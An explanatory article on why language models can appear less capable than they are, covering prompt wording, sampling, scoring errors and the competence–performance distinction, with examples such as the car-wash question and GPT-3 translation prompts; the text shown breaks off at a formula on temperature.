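# Why language models can look less capable than they are

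## What a failed answer does and does not show

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to continue text. Researchers test these models with questions in mathematics, law, programming or everyday reasoning and count the correct answers. Developers use these counts to decide whether a model is ready for a job, and governments use them to judge whether it could help someone do harm.

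A count of correct answers can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may do well on questions whose answers it saw in training. It may also fail a task it can do because the prompt was unclear, an unlucky draw produced a poor answer, the model had too little room for working, or the scorer marked a correct answer wrong. A false negative is a test result that wrongly indicates that a capability is absent. A model's capability is what it can do under stated conditions of prompting, sampling, tools and budget, while its performance is what it did in a particular test. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability through better prompts, more attempts, better tools or further training.

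In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version twenty times under each of several prompts. Given only the question, the model never recommended driving. When Jo told it to act as an expert adviser and to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs. The adviser role alone had made no difference, and the four headings contain no information about cars. A prompt that supplied the facts, including that the user's car was parked in the driveway at home, produced only 6 correct answers in 20. This pilot study covered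 one model and one question, but it shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could answer a question it had failed all twenty times under the bare prompt.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the text so far. The software that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Picking the token is called sampling. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often.

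The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers give more information than the answer a reader sees. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) forced seven models with public weights to answer the car-wash question immediately, and compared the probability of "walk" with that of "drive", the right answer. "Walk" was more probable in six of the seven, by average margins from 2.2 to 13.8 on a natural-logarithm scale. A margin of 2.2 makes "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive", so ordinary sampling would still give the right answer roughly one time in ten. Halving the temperature doubles the margin and cuts that chance to about one in eighty. At a margin of 13.8, ordinary sampling would give the right answer about once in a million draws. A reader who sees one answer from each of the six models will most likely see "walk" every time and miss these differences.

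Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it continues. In Jo's 17 correct runs, the line headed "task" was about getting the car to the car wash, while in the 3 wrong ones it was about getting the person there. Intermediate reasoning written out before the answer is called a chain of thought, and its position matters. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo put the same four headings in the prompt of a working interview-coaching product. That prompt was more than sixty lines long and also told the model to lead with specifics. In one run the model first recommended walking and only then worked through the headings, where it correctly noted that the car had to be there.

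The models discussed so far have been prepared for conversation through post-training, the later training that turns a base model into one that follows instructions, holds conversations or reasons at length. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. A base model has only been trained to predict how text continues, so it may well follow a bare question with more questions, as a quiz sheet would. Testers therefore often put a few solved examples before the real question. A prompt with such examples is called few-shot, and one without them is called zero-shot. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a base model that cannot answer in the format a test demands may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the alternative answers.

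The harness is the software between the model and the tester. It builds the prompts, runs any tools, manages the model's context and records its answers. It also enforces the token budget, which is the number of tokens the model may use before the test stops.

### Gwern's asymmetry

In 2020, after experimenting with GPT-3, a base model OpenAI had just released, the writer Gwern Branwen concluded that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. If a model gives a correct answer that neither the prompt nor luck could have supplied, the answer came from something the model had learned. Missing knowledge is only one of many possible causes of a wrong answer. Gwern compared this to giving a child an IQ test. A child is very unlikely to get a top score by accident, but can easily get a low one by being bored, frightened or unfamiliar with the language. On this view, a tester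 should ask whether any prompt works, and one failed prompt is little evidence that none does.

When GPT-3 failed, Gwern usually suspected four causes. The context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at once, might be too short for the task. The prompt might be bad. The encoding of text into tokens might hide what the question was about, since a model that receives a word as one or two units does not directly see its letters. And random sampling might have picked a poor token even though the model gave a good one a higher probability. Gwern wanted these causes ruled out before anyone concluded that language models would never do something.

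The list dates from when GPT-3 could take in about two thousand tokens. Current models accept vastly more, and post-training has made them far easier to instruct. Bad prompts are still a problem, though, and long contexts allow a new kind. In Jo's follow-up, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 runs with the short four-heading prompt. When the same headings were inside the sixty-line product prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

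The half of the maxim about success needs a condition too. A correct answer is good evidence only if a model without the capability would probably have got it wrong, and the car-wash question has just two answers. Repetition deals with coin-flipping, since ten correct guesses in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024. It does nothing about a model that has a habit of recommending the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 scenarios in two versions that differ by a small edit. In one version a hidden requirement applies, as when the thing to be moved is a couch; in the other it does not, because the couch has become a lamp. Their measure, selectivity, is

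S = P(cautious choice | requirement applies) − P(cautious choice | requirement removed).

A model that always makes the cautious choice gets full marks on the first version but a selectivity of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time it was needed, but also in 18 per cent of trials where it was not, for a selectivity of 0.82. The human raters who had validated the scenarios reached 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because their ratings also decided which scenarios were kept. Only one of the seven models favoured driving to the car wash, and it had just a weak preference for walking anywhere, even to a coffee shop ten metres away.

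Jo never asked about an errand to the car wash that did not need the car, so the 17 correct answers show that the model can reach the right recommendation but leave some doubt about how it does so. Li and colleagues found that a prompt which raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on a set of hidden-requirement questions did not improve its selectivity on the paired questions. The wording of the "task" lines in Jo's transcripts suggests that the four headings brought the car into the reasoning, but a paired question would have tested whether they did. Van Duijn and colleagues state the rule more evenly than Gwern did, saying that neither a single success nor a single failure settles whether a model has a capacity. One complaint about Gwern's maxim is that, taken strictly, it would let someone excuse any number of failures.

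### Three claims of different strength

People who report a failure often confuse three claims: that this prompt failed, that this model cannot do the task, and that no language model can. Each needs much more evidence than the one before. Within days, people discussing the car-wash question had made all three. Jo records that much of the online discussion was about the general inability of language models to infer requirements that people take for granted. The person whose post started the discussion had tried four assistants.

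The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails with the bare prompt is fairly good. It failed in all twenty runs, which puts its true success rate with that prompt at no more than about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The model can still answer the question, because it did so with another prompt. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, run by a company that sells access to such models, found that 11 models answered correctly on a first try and five, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, did so in all ten of their runs. GPT-5 was right seven times in ten. Some of the five may have been right because they tend to recommend the car, but it was never true that language models in general answer "walk".

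Claiming that a model can't answer a particular prompt requires repeated samples. Claiming that it can't do a task requires a serious search through prompts, sampling settings, tools and budgets. The claim should name the conditions searched, because a model that fails without a calculator may succeed with one. Claiming that no language model can do the task, including future ones, requires an argument from how such systems work, and a single model that can do it would refute the claim.

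It is also easy to test the wrong system. According to Gwern, two critics of GPT-3 looked for questions it would fail by trying them in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on an altered version of the model. Another researcher later gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, and it answered half of them correctly.

### Where a correct answer can get lost

Even a claim about one prompt hides several different events. For a mark of "correct", the model's output has to address the task the tester had in mind, the solution has to be right, and the scorer has to recognise it. If correct marks come only by this route, the product rule of probability gives

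P(scored correct) = P(understands the task) × P(solves it, given that) × P(the solution is recorded as correct, given both).

Suppose a model takes the question as intended half the time, solves it in 90 per cent of those cases, and meets a scorer that recognises 80 per cent of its correct solutions. The score is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. A reader who sees only "36 per cent" will probably take the model to be poor at the task, when it solves nine in ten of the problems it has understood. Very different tests can produce the same figure:

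| Main trouble | Understands | Solves, given that | Recorded, given both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Task too hard for the model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Faulty scorer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

The score alone can't distinguish these rows, but an experiment that changes one factor and holds the others fixed can. In the row with the unclear prompt, making the wording perfectly clear would double the score to 0.72, and a perfect scorer would raise it to 0.45. A model that solved every problem it understood would reach only 0.40, so even a large advance in ability would hardly show on such a test.

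The formula fails when a model can get the correct answer by luck. If the model in the example guessed between two options whenever it misunderstood the question, the guesses would add 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20 to its score, raising it to 0.56 with no change in ability.

A scoring error can reduce a model's score to zero. Jo's first scorer looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed every reply that discussed both as ambiguous, so it returned 0 per cent under every prompt, including the ones that later proved to work. The replacement looked for phrases that expressed a recommendation, but it matched them only after Jo removed the asterisks that the model used for bold type. Li and colleagues used a language model as a judge. When they told it about the hidden requirement, it marked nearly every correct answer wrong in the scenarios from which they had removed that requirement.

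The line between understanding a task and solving it is harder to draw. After each failure, Jo asked the model how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and under the bare prompt it corrected itself in 19 cases out of 20. Jo admits that the question was leading, but the model evidently had the relevant fact. Whether its first answer was a failure to understand the task or a failure to solve it depends on what the test was for. If the test was meant to show whether the model knows that washing a car requires the car, the bare prompt obscured the task. If it was meant to show whether the model notices an unstated requirement unaided, a prompt that walks the model through its goal partly helps it do what is being tested.

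Experiments support separating the demands of a test from the knowledge it is meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed this idea from developmental psychology, where a young child may fail a test because its format is too hard. They predicted that demanding formats would hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, and found that pattern across a variety of tasks and openly available models. Such formats therefore exaggerate the difference in knowledge between small and large models.

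### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have worked on this problem for much longer. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. A tired or distracted person can produce broken sentences but still know the grammar. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machine learning, mainly using image classification. Machines sometimes fail in ways that look bizarre to people, and Firestone argued that a failure may come from superficial constraints that keep a system from showing what it knows. Firestone proposed "species-fair" comparisons, in which human and machine work under equivalent constraints.

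Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restated the distinction between performance and competence for language models without relying on a human notion of knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, and a student who knows the material can perform badly because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf then name three causes that can make a competent model fail.

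Auxiliary task demands are requirements of a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested. To find out whether a model is sensitive to subject–verb agreement, a tester can ask it which of two sentences is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and have it reply with a number. The tester can also check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Comparing probabilities often yields better results, because the numbered question also requires the model to judge grammar explicitly. Unequal demands can also distort comparisons between models and people. In one study, human volunteers outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but the volunteers had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the sentences without any preparation. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well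 as the people or better.

Computational limits restrict how much processing a model can do before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that each token of written reasoning extends what they can compute. This is proven for the whole class of models, but only when they must answer at once. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before producing a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions but settled on "glow sticks" after more.

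Mechanistic interference occurs when a model has learned a sound method but another process inside it disrupts that method. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, and found that the networks had formed a general method while memorised answers were still causing errors on new problems. The results improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

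Researchers sometimes disagree entirely over what counts as auxiliary. One group of psychologists reported that language models match people at letter puzzles in which ABC changes to ABE and the solver must change MNO in the same way. Critics shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards the first group's view. Their test is whether the failure arises in the parts of the system that produce its successes, and applying it requires looking inside the model.

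They also argue that psychologists who study people use the distinction to question both successes and failures, while those who study language models use it almost exclusively to question successes. They suspect this comes from a respectable wish not to read human qualities into a machine, and think that wish has become a bias of its own. Buckner had similarly complained in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics examined the performance of machines sceptically but hardly ever applied the same scepticism to the human performance they compared it with.

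The charge fits the literature of 2024 better than that of 2026. Some papers still use the distinction in the older way, to show that models are less capable than they look, and with good reason. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asks which items in a chain are in front of or behind others, and presents each question in two equivalent ways. On the longest chains GPT-4.1 averaged 73 per cent correct but got both versions right in only 57 per cent of pairs, so its accuracy overstated its reliability. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in the other direction in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They wrote 1,145 questions in the style of the car wash, each with an impossible premise obscured by distracting numbers, and the best of twelve models avoided the trap 55 per cent of the time. They had picked questions that make models fail, so the figure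 doesn't measure performance in everyday use. They attribute the problem to a failure of "elicitation, not competence", because models that had noticed the impossible premise and gone along with it anyway could often supply the relevant common sense when asked again without the misleading task.

That verdict is right about what the model knows, but more doubtful about whether it can use that knowledge. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) propose that a failure shows a model lacks a capacity only when no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. The model states that a car wash needs a car when asked, so such an explanation exists for its knowledge of that fact. But applying the fact unprompted to a question about distances is a different capacity, which asking for the fact directly does not test.

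## Prompts that do not tell the model what is wanted

A base model is trained to predict how a text continues, and many texts contain mistakes. Unlike a person sitting an exam, it has not been taught that correct answers are wanted. If a prompt makes a bad answer the likeliest continuation, the model will tend to produce one even when it has learned enough to give a good answer. Researchers met this problem constantly in 2020 and 2021, when they tested GPT-3 and other base models directly. Post-training has greatly reduced it, though prompts can mislead post-trained models too.

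### Continuing a text as its writer would

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021) argued in *larger language models may disappoint you* that good prediction often requires a model not to show what it has learned. The thousands of people who wrote its training texts all had gaps in their knowledge, so a model that predicts those texts well has to predict their errors too. If the writer of a page cannot add, a wrong sum is a good prediction of what comes next. The essay compares the model to a student who takes a maths exam while playing a character of unknown ability. After making one careless slip, the student has to repeat it to stay in character. nostalgebraist published the essay as an unfinished draft and had already dropped some of its claims, but the claim about prediction follows from the way developers train base models.

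Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, gave GPT-3 the title and author's name of an invented story, "They Come From The Earth", and varied the line above them. One version announced an award-winning short story and another simply a short story. A third read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", and the fourth said that the story came from a particular website. Sabeti printed the first five stories that GPT-3 wrote for each version, leaving out four outputs that were not stories, such as a copyright notice. Under the award-winning line, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". Under the website line, some children find odd things in the ground and their parents "called scientists right away to come check it out". The website stories also had more spelling and grammar errors. Sabeti had predicted the ranking and knew which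 prompt had produced each story when judging them, so the twenty stories illustrate the effect more than they measure it. Still, someone who had tried only the website line would have underestimated how well GPT-3 could write.

Careful writing in a model's training data can also lead it to give wrong answers. In *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out that good textbooks print mistaken solutions to explain them. In one public training corpus, they found passages on a common mistake in applying supply and demand and on a wrong solution to a probability problem. A base model that has learned this pattern might answer a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. Scoring software commonly ignores everything after the letter, or stops the model before it writes the explanation.

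### Two ways to misjudge a model that guesses the task

A model tested with an unclear prompt has to work out what the tester wants. This can lead to two errors, which nostalgebraist jokingly called "guess-what-I-mean bias". First, if a model can do the task but misreads the prompt, its score is too low. Second, larger models tend to be better both at the task and at working out which task the prompt describes, but people comparing models of different sizes usually attribute the whole increase in score to skill at the task.

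The product rule from the previous section shows how the two errors combine. Suppose a small model takes a prompt as intended 40 per cent of the time and then solves the problem 80 per cent of the time. A larger model takes it as intended 90 per cent of the time and solves it 85 per cent of the time. With a perfect scorer, and no lucky guesses, their scores are

0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 and 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765.

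The larger model's score is more than twice the smaller model's, although its skill at the task is only five points better. A completely clear prompt would have given 0.80 and 0.85. The unclear prompt therefore makes both models look weaker than they are and exaggerates the benefit of size.

A company whose staff write hasty prompts gains a lot from a model that works out what they meant. For that company, the first pair of numbers matters more than the second, and 0.765 against 0.32 is a fair measure of the gain. The same figures would mislead a researcher who wanted to know whether larger models are better at algebra.

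Searching for a better prompt raises the score, but as nostalgebraist noted, the test then measures the person and the model together, because the person uses their own knowledge of the language and the task. Searching can also bias comparisons between models, since researchers may work harder on prompts for a new, large model than for an old, small one.

### French into English

In the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI reported that the model did better at many tasks when the prompt contained more solved examples. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) doubted many readers' conclusion that GPT-3 was learning the tasks from these examples. A few dozen translated sentences can't teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after reading them must have learned French in training. Perhaps the examples mainly made it clear that a translation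 was wanted.

If so, a clear prompt with no examples should work about as well. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on a standard set of French sentences with two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, which they inferred had 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their "simple colon" prompt labelled the French text "French:" and ended with "English:". Their "master translator" prompt gave the French phrase, followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They also tried to reproduce OpenAI's own prompts. The scores are in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human translation.

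| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, as OpenAI reported it | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's, as reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With no examples, changing OpenAI's prompt to the simple colon prompt raised Curie's score from 18.7 to 33.3, which was also better than the 27.9 it reached with ten examples in OpenAI's format. Adding ten examples to the simple colon prompt gained almost nothing, as one would expect if the two labels had already made the task clear. Adding a single example lowered the score. The outputs suggested that the model had treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one continuous story, so content from the example appeared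 in the translation of the new sentence.

The result is less clear for Babbage, whose simple colon score without examples is slightly below its score with ten examples in OpenAI's format. Neither new prompt equalled the scores OpenAI published for 64 examples. Reynolds and McDonell could not run that many, and most of their reproductions scored below OpenAI's figures for reasons they could not identify, so a direct comparison isn't reliable. The experiment covers only one task and one pair of languages, but it shows that OpenAI's prompt without examples seriously understated how well these models could translate.

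With that prompt, the model often didn't translate at all. It added another sentence in French, or printed blanks and underscores, as if for a student to fill in the answer. Reynolds and McDonell explain that when a French sentence follows the instruction to translate French to English and a colon, it might be only the start of a longer French passage. A line break after the sentence makes a translation more likely, and so does asking for a translation of "this French sentence". With their two prompts, hardly any continuation in French would make sense.

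An average conceals such failures. Suppose half of a model's outputs are translations worth 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other half are not translations and score 0. The mean is 0.20, the same as for a model that translates every sentence badly and scores 0.20 each time. The first model needs a better prompt and the second needs to know more French. (BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set and does not average sentence by sentence, but it hides the mixture in much the same way.)

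If *a* is the share of outputs that attempt the task and *m* is the mean score of those attempts, the overall mean is *a* × *m*. If Curie's attempts were equally good under both prompts, and the simple colon always produced an attempt, then OpenAI's prompt produced an attempt in about 56 per cent of cases (18.7 ÷ 33.3). This estimate is rough and depends on those assumptions, because Reynolds and McDonell did not count the attempts. According to nostalgebraist, a later experiment by a writer called janus separated attempts from non-attempts, and its results seemed to confirm the explanation.

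Reynolds and McDonell recommend publishing scores both with and without the outputs that ignore the task. However, the score without them will be too high if the model skips mainly the long and difficult sentences. Comparing two prompts only on the sentences that the model attempted under both would avoid this.

### The order of the presidents

A prompt can also make an ability seem to appear at a certain model size. OpenAI researchers asked models of different sizes, in a question-and-answer format, who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Very small models gave hardly any probability to the right answers. Somewhat larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest told the two apart. According to a note on the chart of these results, models with 3 billion parameters understand the order of the presidents, while those with 100 million think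 every president is Washington.

This surprised nostalgebraist, who had seen models with under a billion parameters get much more obscure facts right. The replacement prompt was a plain list, headed "List of presidents of the United States", with one name and term of office per line from Washington to Donald Trump. A program fed the whole list to each model once and recorded its prediction for the first token of every name, given the lines above it. The models included the GPT-2 family, whose largest member has only 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller models gave the right token a low probability, but it was often among their ten most likely.

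The list is an easier test than the questions. The lines above each name show the model how far the list has got and give the date the last president left office. About a dozen presidents are a John, a James or a William, so a model that had learned only that these names are common would quite often have the right first token in its top ten. The list must also appear many times in the training data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that small models know the order of the presidents in any useful sense. It is better evidence against the chart's neat stages, because partial knowledge showed up in smaller models than it did with the questions. According to the essay, its results may not carry over to other prompts.

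### Testing GPT-3 through a game

Two critics of GPT-3, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, tested it through AI Dungeon and could not see all of the prompt. When Douglas Summers-Stay retested their failed questions on GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

The game differed from GPT-3 in ways that players could easily miss. Its makers had fine-tuned the model on adventure stories, many of them badly written. The game gave the model only about the last thousand tokens of play and blocked some tokens. The first reply to a player's own prompt came from the older and much weaker GPT-2, to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. Players could not change most of the sampling settings. A question about everyday physics reached the model as the next event in an adventure, where a silly outcome may be a good continuation.

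The retest can't show that the game caused half of the failures, because Marcus and Davis had kept the questions that went wrong. A system that answers every question correctly half the time, at random, would get about half of its failed questions right on a second try, even though nothing about it had changed. To measure how much the game hurt performance, someone would have had to ask both systems the same questions several times, including questions that had gone well.

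GPT-3 itself still got the other half of the questions wrong. Bad prompts may have contributed to those failures too, but the game can't explain them. Using AI Dungeon as a convenient first filter was reasonable as long as the final claims rested on answers from GPT-3, since a failure seen only in the game was evidence about the game rather than about GPT-3.

### From base models to language models in general

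Many studies of reasoning still test base models and report the results as facts about language models. Chan and colleagues object to this with an analogy. Suppose engineers train a program to tell harmless tumours from dangerous ones in medical images, and somebody then tests how well it guesses the patient's sex and finds that it does worse on older patients. This wouldn't show that programs trained to guess sex have the same weakness, because the engineers trained this one for a different task. Similarly, they argue, base model training doesn't aim at valid reasoning, so any valid conclusions a base model produces are a by-product of generating plausible text.

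Chan and colleagues tested models on pairs of short arguments. In one of each pair, the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," has the valid conclusion "Sam made dinner." In the other, the second sentence is "Sam made dinner", and nothing follows about Ann, since Sam might have cooked anyway. A model that simply copies would still give a conclusion in both cases, by picking the name that has not been repeated and adding the words that followed it earlier. The researchers wrote 7,600 prompts of each kind by varying the names and activities, and ran them on 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds exactly as copying would predict.

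The experiment makes it doubtful that these models were applying logic to the valid arguments or committing a fallacy on the invalid ones, though a researcher who saw only one kind might have thought so. It doesn't establish that the models lack any grasp of validity, because it examined only their outputs, not their internal computations. Chan and colleagues also rather conveniently count the few models that did not follow the pattern as support, because their outputs were mostly garbled versions of the predicted sentences. The experiment included no post-trained models, so it can't show whether post-training removes the pattern.

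One objection to the paper is that developers now often mix instructions and worked answers into the data for base models, which blurs the line between pretraining and post-training. Chan and colleagues accept this, but reply that such data still contains plenty of faulty reasoning that nobody has tried to remove. Another objection is that a base model's score often predicts how well it will do after post-training. They agree that this makes the scores useful to developers. But when the score rises after post-training, it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from better reasoning and how much from following the instruction to answer. Comparisons between small and large models have the same problem, as nostalgebraist found.

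Solved examples in the prompt show a base model that correct answers should follow, but the model may also copy the examples' format or how often each answer occurs in them. So Chan and colleagues recommend testing post-trained models when the question is about reasoning. A base model's failure is still good evidence about that model with that prompt. To conclude more than that, a researcher has to show that the prompt made a correct answer the expected continuation.

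### What post-training changes and what it leaves

In the most common first stage of post-training, developers collect instructions and good responses to them, and join each pair into one text with special markers that show where the instruction ends and the response begins. They train the model to predict only the response. Since a successful answer always follows the response marker in these texts, it becomes the most likely continuation there. Later stages may train the model to favour better responses over worse ones, or reward answers that pass a program's check. The model still predicts tokens, but in most conversations it is no longer likely to produce a wrong answer in the style of a weak writer.

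A test of three small reasoning models from different developers suggests how strong the change is. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) told each model to play a role, from kindergarten child to university teacher, and gave it 1,568 multiple-choice questions from school examinations. The models largely adopted the voice of the role but kept their knowledge. They correctly answered between 81 and 90 per cent of the questions that were too advanced for the role, compared with between 86 and 92 per cent of all questions without a role. GPT-3's stories, by contrast, had become worse when the opening line implied a worse writer. The comparison with GPT-3 is loose, since fiction and multiple-choice tests are very different and Sarapat and colleagues stated the role outright, while Sabeti's prompts only hinted at an author.

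Some prompts could still make the models answer badly, but the wording that worked differed between models. An instruction to answer "idk" to anything too advanced for the role cut the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B on those questions from 90 to 43 per cent, but left OLMo-3-7B-Think, from a different family, at 80 per cent. OLMo's accuracy on the advanced questions fell to 25 per cent when a description of the role's limits was combined with a response whose opening was already written in the role. Its accuracy on questions suited to the role also fell, from 88 to 51 per cent. The description alone had almost no effect. So post-training had not removed the earlier tendency to continue a text in the way it began.

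Post-training also gives models habits about what to write when the prompt leaves the choice open. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None solved its problem by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything similar. When Shigemura asked for examples of such solutions, the models supplied them in 75 of 90 attempts. The study is weak. Shigemura classified all the outputs alone and counted doubtful cases as ordinary solutions, and listing such solutions is easier than building a story around one. We also don't know how often human writers would have used one under the same prompts. But it would clearly be a mistake to infer from the 300 outputs that these models don't know of such solutions.

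### Wording and layout

A model can score very differently even on prompts that mean the same thing. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts for several openly available models. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. The sensitivity remained in larger models, with more examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions.

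The largest difference in the study was 76 points, and a typical one would be smaller. The models are also three years old, so the figure is weak evidence of how far formatting moves the scores of current ones. A more lasting finding is that how well a format suits one model only weakly predicts how well it suits another. If model A scores 70 in one format and 50 in another, while model B scores 60 and 65, the winner depends on the format. Using the same prompt for every model may therefore favour the model that happens to suit it, even though it seems fair.

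Wording still affects much newer models. Jo found that the four headings mostly did not work with Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside a long product prompt. But that prompt also added other instructions, whereas Sclar and colleagues kept the meaning fixed. Their result is therefore more troubling for anyone who reports a score from a single prompt.

### Short answers and the ranking of models

If models respond differently to the same prompt, a poor prompt may make a large model look worse than a small one. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports such a case. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five well-known tests. On 115 of the problems, small models, with up to 10 billion parameters, did better than models with 70 billion or more. Hakim suspected that the large models introduced errors by writing too much.

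Hakim then ran three small and four large models on those 115 problems under three kinds of prompt. The control prompt for most tests was the question followed by "Answer:". The brief prompt asked for a solution in under 50 words for mathematics, an answer of ten words or fewer for reading comprehension, and a letter with one sentence of explanation for multiple choice. The direct prompt asked for the answer alone. Under the brief prompt, the large models' typical output fell from 197 tokens to 78.

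| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Lead of small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Direct | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

With the brief prompt, the small models still did better overall, but the large models overtook them on two of the five tests. On the school mathematics test, which had 13 problems, the large models went from 13 points behind to 8 points ahead. On the science and mathematics test, which had 11 problems, they went from 27 points behind to 16 points ahead. The reversal in the paper's title is therefore based on 24 problems. The brief prompt made no useful difference on reading comprehension.

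Hakim concludes that the large models already had the ability and that long answers had masked it. That is plausible for some of the problems, but the way the study chose them would produce part of the same pattern by itself. All 115 were problems on which large models had done badly and small ones well under the original prompt. Where a result depended on a quirk of that prompt's wording, almost any new wording would tend to help the large models and hurt the small ones. The study did not check for this by testing a reworded prompt that did not ask for brevity. Hakim also did not try the brief prompt on the 715 problems where large models had done better, and it might have lowered their scores there.

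Another flaw affects the 68 multiple-choice problems among the 115. Only the brief prompt asked for a letter. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it found no letter, so some of the improvement may have come from answers that were easier for the program to read. Hakim checked a random sample of 200 responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5 per cent of them correctly. But reading errors would be more common among problems chosen because large models failed them.

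The choice of models also raises doubts. Two of the four "large" models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and the paper's two lists of the models in this experiment do not agree. One of the four, from DeepSeek, appears in the full list of models only as a base model, and a base model given a bare question may ramble for the reasons that applied to GPT-3. Hakim acknowledges picking large models that were especially prone to long answers, so the narrowing of the gap is an upper estimate. All the models in the experiment date from 2023 or 2024.

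Even so, the study is useful evidence against nostalgebraist's expectation that unclear prompts would exaggerate the advantage of large models. Hu and Frank's finding that demanding formats hurt weaker models most supports that expectation, but on Hakim's problems the bare prompt worked against the large models instead. A tester therefore cannot tell from the size of a model which way a poor prompt will bias a comparison, and can find out only by running the models under more than one prompt.

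## Sampling that hides what the model knows

Even with a clear prompt, the answer a tester sees depends on the decoding method, the rule that the software running the model uses to pick each token. This rule can produce a bad answer from good probabilities. Gwern listed this problem among the four usual causes of GPT-3's failures, and experiments on newer models have since measured how large the effect can be.

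### From probabilities to one visible answer

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*. The software divides the scores by the temperature, τ, and converts them into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / τ).

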